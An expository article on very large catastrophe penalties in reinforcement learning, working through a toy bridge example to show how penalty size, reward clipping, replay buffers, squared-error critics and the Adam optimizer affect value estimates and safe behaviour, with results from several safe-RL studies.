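# Very large catastrophe penalties in reinforcement learning: value estimation, training instability and lost severity

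## How a catastrophe penalty enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In some tasks a disaster is possible, such as a walking robot falling or an automatic insulin pump overdosing a patient. The designer then has to use that single number to express that the disaster is far worse than a poor score. The most direct way is to give the disaster a very large negative reward, $-M$, where $M$ is the catastrophe penalty.

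*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) studied learned controllers for simulated diabetes patients. Adding a large termination penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% on a subset of six patients. The penalty was crucial for controllers trained from scratch but unnecessary for those that started from an existing policy. Training conditions also mattered. A run that varied the meal schedules and sensor noise during training failed 0.15% of the time, against 2.05% for a run that did not.

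The designer's choice of $M$ affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, though. The algorithm estimates averages from samples, often rescales or truncates them, and then adjusts what the agent does. Each of these steps can change how much influence $M$ has.

### Agent, reward and value

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that observes a state $s$ (the situation it is in) and picks an action $a$. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions based on the state, and it usually assigns a probability to each action. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and a new state. In an episodic task, this repeats until the agent reaches a terminal state, and then a new episode begins.

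The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. Penalties are discounted in the same way, so a penalty of −10,000 for a catastrophe 100 steps ahead adds about −3,660.

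Returns depend on chance, so the agent's objective is the expected return, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. If an action leads at once to catastrophe with probability $p$, the catastrophe contributes $-pM$ to that action's value, so a large enough $M$ can greatly lower the value even when $p$ is very small.

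### Critics, targets and policy updates

The agent does not know the probabilities and has to estimate values from experience. The critic is the learned function that does the estimating, nowadays usually a neural network. After a step, the algorithm computes a target $y$, a number that stands in for the true value, and moves the critic's estimate part of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

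The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. (A neural network cannot change one estimate in isolation, so there the algorithm changes the network's weights in a direction that reduces the gap.)

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the one-step target in the form that most later work takes over. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, with this target:

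$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has ended} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At a terminal step, the target is the reward alone. At any other step, it is the reward plus the critic's own estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Using the critic's estimate in its own target is called bootstrapping. When a catastrophe ends the episode, the target is therefore $-M$, as in the upper line. The estimates for earlier states change only afterwards, through the bootstrapped targets in the lower line.

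Three further pieces of machinery matter for what happens to that $-M$.

A replay buffer stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws random batches for its updates. DQN's buffer held the most recent million frames and overwrote the oldest, whatever they contained. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) points out that once the catastrophic episodes have dropped out of the buffer, the updated critic stops discouraging the states that led to them, however large the penalty was.

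A target network is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the $Q(s',a')$ in the target. Without one, every update to the critic also shifts the target it is supposed to match, which Murphy compares to a network chasing its own tail. With one, the target stays fixed until the algorithm refreshes the copy.

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly. It makes actions that led to good returns more probable and actions that led to bad ones less so. Most versions weight each adjustment by the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

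$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Subtracting $V_\pi(s)$ makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor and the critic estimates $V_\pi(s)$, so a penalty can affect the policy through both the sampled reward and the critic's estimate.

### The bridge example

A small decision problem is enough to follow the penalty through all of this. An agent stands at a river with two actions available. It can cross a risky bridge, which pays +1 with probability 0.999 and ends in catastrophe with probability 0.001, at a reward of −10,000. Or it can take a safe detour, which always pays +0.5. Either way the episode then ends. With only one step, discounting and bootstrapping drop out, and the value of each action is just its average reward:

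$$Q(\text{cross}) = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-10{,}000) = 0.999 - 10 = -9.001$$

$$Q(\text{detour}) = 0.5$$

An agent that maximizes expected return takes the detour, and by a wide margin. For a general penalty, crossing is worth $0.999 - 0.001M$. That falls below 0.5 exactly when

$$M > \frac{0.999 - 0.5}{0.001} = 499.$$

| Catastrophe penalty $M$ | Value of crossing | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- |
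| 100 | 0.899 | cross |
| 499 | 0.5 | tie |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | detour |
| 10,000 | −9.001 | detour |

Above the threshold the exact size of $M$ makes no difference to which action is better here. An agent with perfect value estimates behaves the same at $M = 500$ as at $M = 10{,}000$. (How a designer should arrive at the number in the first place is a separate question.)

The value of −9.001 is hard to learn because each crossing produces a target of either +1 or −10,000, and the agent has to average over a great many crossings to reach it. Anything in the algorithm that treats the rare target differently from the common one changes that average.

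To convert these numbers to advantages, suppose the policy currently crosses half the time. The state's value is then $0.5 \times (-9.001) + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx -4.25$, so crossing has an advantage of about −4.75 and the detour about +4.75. With exact advantages, a policy gradient moves the policy steadily towards the detour.

### Severity and effective penalty

Severity is the ratio of $M$ to the ordinary rewards, which expresses how bad the designer intends the catastrophe to be. At the bridge, the catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a successful crossing is good. Severity can't be judged from the value of $M$ alone, because dividing every reward by 100 would reduce $M$ to 100 and the threshold from 499 to 4.99 but leave the severity unchanged.

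Many algorithms do something to large rewards, targets or errors that is less even-handed than dividing everything by 100. To compare them it helps to translate the outcome back into a penalty. The effective penalty is the penalty that, under exact learning of expected return, would give the value that the altered learner actually arrives at. If the learner settles on a value $v$ for crossing, solving $v = 0.999 - 0.001M$ for $M$ gives

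$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.999 - v}{0.001} = 999 - 1000v.$$

An agent that learns $v = -9.001$ has an effective penalty of 10,000, the full amount the designer specified. One that learns $v = 0$ has an effective penalty of 999, about a tenth of that amount, and still takes the detour. At $v = 0.6$ the effective penalty is 399 and the agent crosses. If an algorithm has multiplied all rewards by a common factor, $v$ must be converted back to the original scale before the formula applies.

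Each mechanism then passes if its effective penalty stays above 499. This test is fairly lenient because $M = 10{,}000$ is about twenty times the threshold, so a mechanism can remove most of the penalty and still pass. A rarer disaster would make the test stricter. If the bridge collapsed once in 10,000 crossings, the threshold would be 4,999, and a mechanism that reduces the penalty from 10,000 to 2,000 would fail, although it passes for the original bridge.

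### Unstable learning and the wrong trade-off

A large penalty can make training unstable, or it can lead the agent to learn the wrong trade-off. The usual fixes for instability often cause the second problem. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016), a paper about rewards of very different sizes, covers both.

Leaving a very large penalty at its full size can make training unstable. A target much larger in magnitude than all earlier ones may produce an update large enough to harm learning. Because deep networks are highly non-linear, a big step can move their parameters into a region where errors are high everywhere. In the bridge example, the critic might receive +1 several hundred times in a row and then −10,000.

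A penalty can also hinder learning without making training unstable. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), an agent earned reward for moving forward and paid a penalty for failing. Early in training, its critic predicted almost no forward progress, probably because the failure penalties dominated. Over ten trials, gradually raising the weight on the failure penalty from 0.01 to 1 gave clearly better early progress than keeping the weight constant.

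With that remedy, a competent learner learns to cross the bridge while the weight is low. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty of 10,000 counts as 100, and crossing is optimal at that penalty. It stays optimal until the weight passes 0.0499. Whether crossing during this period is acceptable depends on whether catastrophes during training hurt anyone.

Shrinking a catastrophe penalty relative to other rewards can make the agent learn the wrong trade-off. DQN replaced all rewards with their signs, +1 or −1, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the agent then could not tell large rewards from small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues went further, writing that such clipping "changes the objective" and sometimes produces qualitatively different behaviour. Training can still run smoothly, with the agent converging on a good solution to a different problem from the one the designer posed.

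Lost severity is much harder to notice than instability. An unstable run usually shows up in the plots that people already watch, because the critic's error spikes, value estimates diverge or the average return collapses. If the effective penalty for a learner at the bridge has shrunk to 100, its critic settles at 0.899 for crossing, the typical error is small, and the agent always crosses. In an evaluation of 100 episodes, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is $0.999^{100}$, about 90%. The average return is then 1.0, twice the 0.5 that an agent with the correct behaviour earns, so anyone comparing the two agents' curves would probably choose the wrong one.

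Even when a catastrophe occurs during evaluation, it may be hard to see in the plot. With the original rewards, one catastrophe in 100 episodes lowers the average to about −99. If the plot uses rewards clipped to the range −1 to +1, the average falls only from 1.0 to 0.98. Robust statistics have a similar effect. Murphy relays the advice to summarize noisy experiments by the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This is sensible for most purposes, but if fewer than a quarter of the scores include a catastrophe, it discards all of those scores.

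An obvious precaution is to count catastrophes separately from reward, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did in *Trial without Error*. They defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes and trained agents with a penalty for causing them. The penalty exceeded the highest possible return by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no score could offset a catastrophe. They could not set such a penalty in Space Invaders because their DQN clipped rewards. Agents kept causing catastrophes in all three games, and the rate did not appear to be approaching zero.

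Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause in Pong. They used a separate classifier to intercept catastrophic actions and counted how often the agent attempted one. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode while it was learning. Setting the learning rate to zero reduced this to 0.003, and also turning off random action selection reduced it to 0. While learning continued, the policy's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause another one to relearn it.

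This case does not fit neatly into either kind of failure, because the penalty was large enough, the rewards were unclipped, and the agent still became good at Pong. It suggests that a learner's effective penalty is better treated as a quantity that changes during training than as a constant. The equivalent at the bridge would be an effective penalty that is usually far above 499 but occasionally falls below it, with the agent crossing whenever that happens.

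## What the size of the penalty means

Any penalty above 499 keeps an exact learner off the bridge, so what a designer gains by setting it to 10,000 instead of 500 depends on the penalty's purpose.

### Scale and zero point

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive constant $c$. Every return then grows by the factor $c$, and so does every expected return:

$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c\,r_t + \gamma c\,r_{t+1} + \dots\right] = c\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

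Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which actions are worth more than others, so the optimal policy stays the same. The severity of a penalty is therefore the ratio of its size to the size of the other rewards.

At the bridge, adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio of the penalty to the success reward but not which action is better. Adding 10 makes the rewards 11 for a successful crossing, 10.5 for the detour and −9,990 for a catastrophe. The ratio falls from 10,000 to about 908, but both actions gain 10 in value, so the detour is still better by the same margin. Strictly, the choice depends on the ratio of two differences, the 10,001 between a successful crossing and a catastrophe and the 0.5 between a successful crossing and the detour. Comparing $M$ with ordinary rewards works as a shorthand as long as the zero point stays fixed.

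In longer tasks, adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour, because the agent can influence how many steps there are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* describes an example. Its reward was the negative of a risk score, so the controller could avoid further negative rewards by driving the patient's glucose to a level that ended the episode. A termination penalty of 100,000 removed that incentive. For comparison, a glucose level of 70 mg/dL has a risk score of 25, and staying there for ever with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a return of $-25/(1-0.99) = -2{,}500$. When the researchers later adapted trained controllers to new patients, they replaced the penalty with a bonus of 100 added to every reward, so that keeping the patient alive longer increased the return.

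Scale invariance also requires that the agent maximize only reward. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in the glucose study, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. If a designer multiplies the rewards by 100 without changing the weight on that bonus, the bonus becomes a hundredth as large relative to the rewards, and the optimal policy becomes less random.

### Threshold, price and learning signal

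A designer may intend $M$ as a threshold: a number high enough that unsafe actions lose to safe ones.

The designer may also intend $M$ as a price, which fixes how much risk the agent should accept for a given gain. Crossing beats the detour by 0.5 when it succeeds, so with a collapse probability of $p$ it is the better action when

$$p < \frac{0.5}{1 + M}.$$

With $M = 10{,}000$, the agent accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 20,000. With $M = 500$, it accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If a bridge collapses once in 5,000 crossings, the agent crosses it when $M = 500$ but takes the detour when $M = 10{,}000$.

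Finally, $M$ is the size of a learning signal, since it enters the targets and updates directly. Penalties of 10,000 and 20,000 therefore give different learning signals even where they imply the same optimal action. In the glucose study, removing the termination penalty during adaptation made returns more consistent over training and the policy gradient steadier.

These purposes can conflict. Someone who chose $M$ to express how much risk is acceptable should change it only after changing their mind about that risk, whereas someone who treats $M$ as a learning signal will adjust it until the training curves look good.

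### Thresholds when outcomes are certain

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out a sufficient penalty for deterministic tasks, in which each action has only one possible outcome. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a safety violation always follows within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

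Violations in their setup are absorbing, so the agent stays in the violation state and receives $-C$ at every step forever. The discounted total equals a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on arrival. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin, for a return of

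$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ at each step, which comes to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

(The definition counts $H^*$ from the irrecoverable state, which comes one step after the unsafe action, so a strict bound would have $H^*+1$ in the exponent and be slightly higher.)

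With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in their experiments, $H^* = 10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ must exceed $1/0.904 - 1 = 0.106$, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. An agent that takes the unsafe action can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward over ten steps, and a penalty of 10.6 arriving ten steps later is also worth 9.56 after discounting.

| Steps to violation $H^*$ | Single penalty needed, rewards 0 to 1 | Single penalty needed, rewards −1 to 1 |
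| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.6 | 121 |
| 100 | 173 | 446 |
| 500 | 15,100 | 30,300 |

The threshold grows exponentially with the delay because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant catastrophe. It also rises when ordinary rewards can be negative, because a safe future might then be worth as little as −100, and the catastrophe has to be worse than that.

Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm that recomputed $C$ from the rewards observed so far, on four simulated robots that could fall over or hit their heads. It had far fewer violations than several existing safety methods and performed about as well. The algorithm also learned a model of the robot's dynamics and used it to look ahead, which the other methods did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

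In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a related theorem for deterministic systems. If failure is avoidable from the starting state, and follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, then there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy never fails and earns as much as any never-failing policy can. This threshold has the same exponential dependence on the time to failure. So if one state where failure is unavoidable leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one.

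The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards ordinary behaviour. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and compared three reward functions under which failure was equally bad. With a reward of 1 at the target equilibrium and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, the satellite could still earn reward after failure had become unavoidable, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. A reward function with deductions for speed and thrust required a penalty of 136.

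### Thresholds when outcomes are random

Neither result applies directly to the bridge, where the risky action usually succeeds. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treated random outcomes, in undiscounted tasks that finish in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, which need not be zero. (What appears to be a later version of this work is *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026).)

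Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to any ending, over all states and all policies that eventually reach one. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies one finds the state where their chances differ most, and $\kappa$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs:

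$$\kappa = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2} \max_s \left| P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe}) - P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe}) \right|$$

The Minmax penalty is then the reward

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{ R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa} \right\},$$

and their theorem states that any lower reward at the unsafe endings makes the optimal policy safe. Roughly, $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ is the most that an agent could gain in ordinary reward by taking more risk, and $\kappa$ is the least extra probability of catastrophe that it would take on in return.

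At the bridge every episode lasts one step, so $D = 1$. The riskier action ends safely with probability 0.999 and the safer one with probability 1, so $\kappa = 0.001$. Their ordinary rewards are 1 and 0.5, respectively. The formula gives $-0.5/0.001 = -500$, and the exact threshold is −499.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a four-state "chain-walk". From the start, one action leads to the goal in two steps and the other leads straight to an unsafe state. Each step gives a reward of −1, so without an extra penalty the agent prefers the unsafe state, for a total of −1 instead of −2. When outcomes are certain, $D = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the Minmax penalty is −2, exactly the value at which the agent switches to the goal.

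Now suppose each move can go wrong with probability $p$. A failed first move leads to the other action's destination, and a failed second step has to be repeated. At $p = 0.25$, $\kappa$ falls to 0.5 and the Minmax penalty becomes −4, but comparing the two returns directly puts the switch at about −2.33. The theorem also states that any penalty milder than $\bar{R}$ gives an unsafe optimal policy, which is too strong. The chain-walk results themselves include milder penalties that still produced safe policies, so the formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty.

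An agent rarely knows $D$ or $\kappa$ in advance. The practical version of ROSARL replaces the formula with the difference between the lowest and highest value estimates so far, which in effect assumes $\kappa = 1$. The penalty can still grow if accidents lower those estimates. In the bridge example, the penalty would start at about −1, and a collapse once in 1,000 crossings would hardly change it, so the agent would keep crossing.

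### Is a larger penalty always safer?

These threshold results seem to support a simple rule: when in doubt, make $M$ larger. Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Some finite penalty is large enough to make every unsafe action worse than the safe alternatives.
2. The designer doesn't know exactly where that threshold lies.
3. Above the threshold, the size of the penalty has no effect on the optimal policy.
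4. The agent finds the optimal policy whatever the size of the penalty.

If all four premises hold, too small a penalty leads to catastrophes and too large a penalty does no harm, so the designer should err on the large side. The argument is sound for exact optimization in a deterministic task where some policy never fails. *Safe Value Functions* proves the first and third premises under its theorem's conditions, and the fourth follows from exact optimization. The second, that the designer doesn't know the threshold, is hard to dispute in any realistic task.

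#### When every policy carries some risk

Suppose the detour also ends in catastrophe, once in 10,000 trips. The agent can instead stay on the bank for a reward of 0, where a flood kills it with probability 1 in 100,000. Its best action now depends on $M$ over a wide range:

| Catastrophe penalty $M$ | Best action | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below about 555 | cross | 1 in 1,000 |
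| about 555 to 5,555 | detour | 1 in 10,000 |
| above about 5,555 | stay on the bank | 1 in 100,000 |

With $M = 10{,}000$ the agent never travels. Raising $M$ reduces the risk, as the rule implies, but each reduction also lowers the ordinary reward the agent earns. A designer who wrote 10,000 only to mean "a lot" has chosen one of these trade-offs without considering it. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect that when disturbances leave no reliably safe region, penalizing failure makes the resulting controllers less optimal.

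A penalty is also a poor way to set a risk budget. If the designer in the original bridge example will tolerate one catastrophe per 2,000 episodes, the best policy within that budget crosses half the time. But an exact learner crosses either always or never, unless the penalty is exactly at the threshold. At the threshold, crossing every time has the same expected return as crossing half the time, so the penalty still doesn't favor the policy the designer wants. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

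#### When the agent learns from samples

The fourth premise fails more often. An agent at the original bridge has about an even chance of making 693 crossings without a collapse ($0.999^{693} \approx 0.5$). Until the first collapse, it has only received +1 for crossing, so the size of $M$ has not affected it.

A large $M$ can also mislead the agent after a collapse. A much sturdier bridge might collapse once in 100,000 crossings. With $M = 10{,}000$, crossing it is worth about 0.90 and is the right choice. But if a collapse occurs within the first 1,000 crossings, the agent's average over those crossings is about −9. The agent then switches to the detour and, unless it keeps exploring, never gathers the data that would correct the estimate. A larger $M$ makes such an accident harder to outweigh and adds noise to the updates.

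Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for a drawback of this kind in a small gridworld. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 per step and had to avoid a lava square, while a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They trained a tabular Q-learning agent with lava rewards between −5 and 0, for 10,000 episodes in each of 70 runs. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, and large penalties made learning converge more slowly. They reported both effects on normalized scales, so the results establish the direction of the trade-off but not its size. In a further test, the agent learned its own penalty, which grew as its moves became more random. Its failure rate rose too, because it started next to the lava and no policy could remove the risk.

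Massiani and colleagues, whose theorem provides the best support for large penalties, still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because an arbitrarily large one may lead to poor exploration or a numerically ill-conditioned problem. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values, since changing the estimate for an unsafe state can also change the estimates for safe ones.

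#### Two experiments

The glucose study is the better evidence for large penalties, since catastrophic failures became far rarer with the termination penalty. But the study compared a very large penalty with none, in a task whose reward otherwise favoured ending early. It supports setting the penalty above the threshold and provides little evidence about whether to raise it further.

The penalty also didn't make training reliable. When the researchers tested the controllers from the last round of training, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophe. They reduced the rate to 0.07% by choosing, for each patient, a version from training that had kept glucose above 30 mg/dL on separate validation data.

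*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested larger penalties on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal behind two pillars it could not observe. Each step inside a pillar carried a penalty of 0.2 and did not end the episode. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in testing, so the arm needed to keep some distance from them to remain safe. Hao raised the collision penalty 25-fold and 50-fold, and compared the results with those from adding a potential field, a reward term that penalized the arm for coming within 80 mm of a pillar.

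| Reward | Training runs | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus potential field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

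The 25-fold increase made no discernible difference to the clearance. The 50-fold increase helped somewhat, but unevenly. With the widest pillars, only two of its ten runs kept a safe success rate above 50%, compared with all 30 runs that used the potential field. Hao tested only these penalties at length, in a single simulated task, and does not rule out that an even larger one would work, although it might also make the reward for reaching the goal negligible by comparison.

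At the training radius, increasing the penalty 50-fold lowered the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0%. But however large $M$ is, a collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, whether the arm is 1 mm or 50 mm from the surface. Because every step was also penalized, the reward favored the shortest path that avoided contact, whereas the potential field favored staying further away.

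## How rare, huge targets distort the critic

Fitting a critic to its targets is a regression problem. Training changes the critic's parameters to reduce a loss, usually half the squared error between the estimate $Q$ and the target $y$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q - y)^2$$

Over many samples, this loss is smallest when $Q$ equals the mean of the targets, so it suits the estimation of expected return.

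In the bridge example, a critic trained only on successful crossings values them at about 1. Its errors on these crossings are no larger than 1. If its estimate starts at 0, the first success gives an error of 1 and a loss of 0.5. At the first collapse, the target is −10,000, which gives an error of about 10,000 and a loss of about 50 million. The error is about ten thousand times as large as at the first success, and the loss is about a hundred million times as large.

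An error of this size is expected even when the critic is accurate. At the correct estimate of −9.001, each success produces an error of about +10, and each collapse produces an error of about −9,991. Successes are 999 times as common, so the errors cancel on average.

The critic's estimate is unstable because only collapses lower it, and each does so in a single large update. If a critic stores one number for crossing and uses a learning rate of 0.01, one collapse moves the estimate from 1 to −99. Each later success closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so after about 530 successes the estimate is above 0.5 again and crossing looks better than the detour. The chance of that many successes in a row is 59%. A smaller learning rate averages over more crossings but slows down everything else the critic learns.

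Even in a batch, one collapse can dominate the error. If a batch of 32 crossings contains one collapse and each success has an error of 1, the collapse accounts for 99.7% of the summed error.

The Atari game Asterix contains an outlier like this by accident. Its six-digit score counter resets at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a one-step reward of −1,000,000. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes this reset and calls it "disruptive to any agent".

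### Linear growth in the last layer, quadratic growth below it

Even multiplying every reward by the same constant $c$, which leaves the task unchanged, multiplies the squared loss by $c^2$. *POISE* (2026) derives this for a critic whose outputs scale with the rewards, and adds that it does not follow that training takes a scaled version of the same path. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked out what happens inside the network. They write the critic as a linear last layer on top of learned features:

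$$f(x) = W h_\theta(x) + b$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ holds the features that the lower layers compute from the input, $\theta$ holds the parameters of those layers, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the last layer. With the error $\delta = f(x) - y$ and a learning rate $\alpha$, gradient descent on the squared loss makes two updates:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,\delta\,h_\theta(x)^\top$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,J\,W^\top \delta$$

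The matrix $J$ describes how the features respond to changes in $\theta$. The update to $W$ is proportional to the error $\delta$, so it grows in proportion to the targets, which is appropriate because larger targets need larger output weights. The update to $\theta$ contains the product of $W$ and $\delta$, which both grow in proportion to the targets, so this update grows with the square of the targets. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers, even though the output weights already account for the larger scale.

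The quadratic growth assumes that $W$ has had time to adapt. At the first collapse, $W$ still fits targets of around 1, so the lower layers receive an update about ten thousand times the ordinary size, not a hundred million times. That can be bad enough. A network with only two weights shows why. Let $f(x) = w\theta x$, with $w = 2$ and $\theta = 0.5$, and give crossing the input 1 and the detour the input 0.5. The network then values crossing at 1 and the detour at 0.5. A single update on a collapse changes both estimates:

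| | Crossing | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the collapse | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After it, learning rate 0.0001 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| After it, learning rate 0.001 | 58.5 | 29.3 |

At the higher learning rate, both weights become negative, so their product is positive. The penalty has raised the estimated value of crossing from 1 to 58.5. The designer would not have noticed a problem with this learning rate in ordinary training, since an error of 1 moves the estimate by only about 0.004.

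### Features that safe and unsafe states share

The estimate for the detour changed in both rows, although the update contained no data about the detour. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, use a formula that covers this effect in networks of any size. To a first approximation, one update on a pair $(\bar{s},\bar{a})$ changes the estimate for another pair $(s,a)$ by

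$$\Delta Q(s,a) \approx -\alpha\, K(s,a;\bar{s},\bar{a})\,\delta, \qquad K(s,a;\bar{s},\bar{a}) = \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)^\top \nabla_\theta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a}).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. The kernel $K$ is large when the two estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way.

Suppose the kernel between a safe action and the crossing is 1% of the kernel between the crossing and itself. If a collapse lowers the estimate for crossing by 1,000, the safe action's estimate falls by 10, which is twenty times the difference between a successful crossing and the detour. The agent's choice in a state stays the same if the estimates for all its actions there fall equally, but nothing guarantees that they do. Yang and colleagues computed the kernel for two common kinds of network on a one-dimensional state space and found large values between different states.

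Schaul and colleagues measured a related kind of interference. They trained one network with ten outputs, which estimated values for five discount factors, each with clipped and unclipped rewards. The outputs with unclipped rewards and high discount factors dominated the loss, and the agent performed about as well as one with a single output. Rescaling each output's errors separately made all ten outputs more accurate and substantially raised scores across 57 games, with one run per game. This fix doesn't apply directly to the bridge, where success and collapse are two outcomes of the same action, because rescaling only the collapse's error would change the mean that the critic estimates.

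### How far Adam offsets the scale

Many deep reinforcement learning systems use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. Schaul and colleagues recorded losses and update sizes on 12 Atari games. Updates were roughly the same size for all losses above about 1, and smaller for losses below that. Explicit rescaling did not meaningfully improve their single-output agent's performance, which they attribute mainly to Adam. With plain gradient descent, performance stayed close to random at every learning rate they tried.

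These results concern loss scales that persist for some time. For an isolated spike, Adam's formulas give a less comfortable answer. Adam keeps an average $m$ of the gradients and an average $v$ of their squares, and steps in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Schaul and colleagues used decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, respectively. If a parameter's gradients have long been about 1 and one of 10,000 arrives, then

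$$m \approx 0.9 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 \approx 1{,}000, \qquad \sqrt{v} \approx \sqrt{1 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000^2} \approx 316.$$

The step is about 3.2 times the normal size instead of 10,000 times. The spike keeps moving the parameter as $m$ fades over the next few dozen updates, by about 32 normal steps in total. The denominator fades much more slowly. An ordinary gradient contributes about 1/316 of its usual step right after the spike, and still only about 1/26 after 5,000 more updates.

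Adam prevents the explosion, but it slows ordinary learning afterwards and can weaken the penalty. If collapses recur often enough to keep $\sqrt{v}$ high, Adam divides common and rare gradients by about the same number, which mostly preserves their ratio. But if collapses are tens of thousands of updates apart, a gradient that should count 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one counts only about 32 times as much.

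### Squared-error critics in recent work

Newer designs often abandon the squared error. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a critic trained with it "susceptible to outliers" and switches to one that outputs probabilities over a fixed set of returns, trained with a classification loss. *XQC* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer such losses, based on the condition number of the loss, which is the ratio between its steepest and shallowest curvature. When this ratio is high, a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the shallow ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the condition number has an upper bound for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, but not for the squared error.

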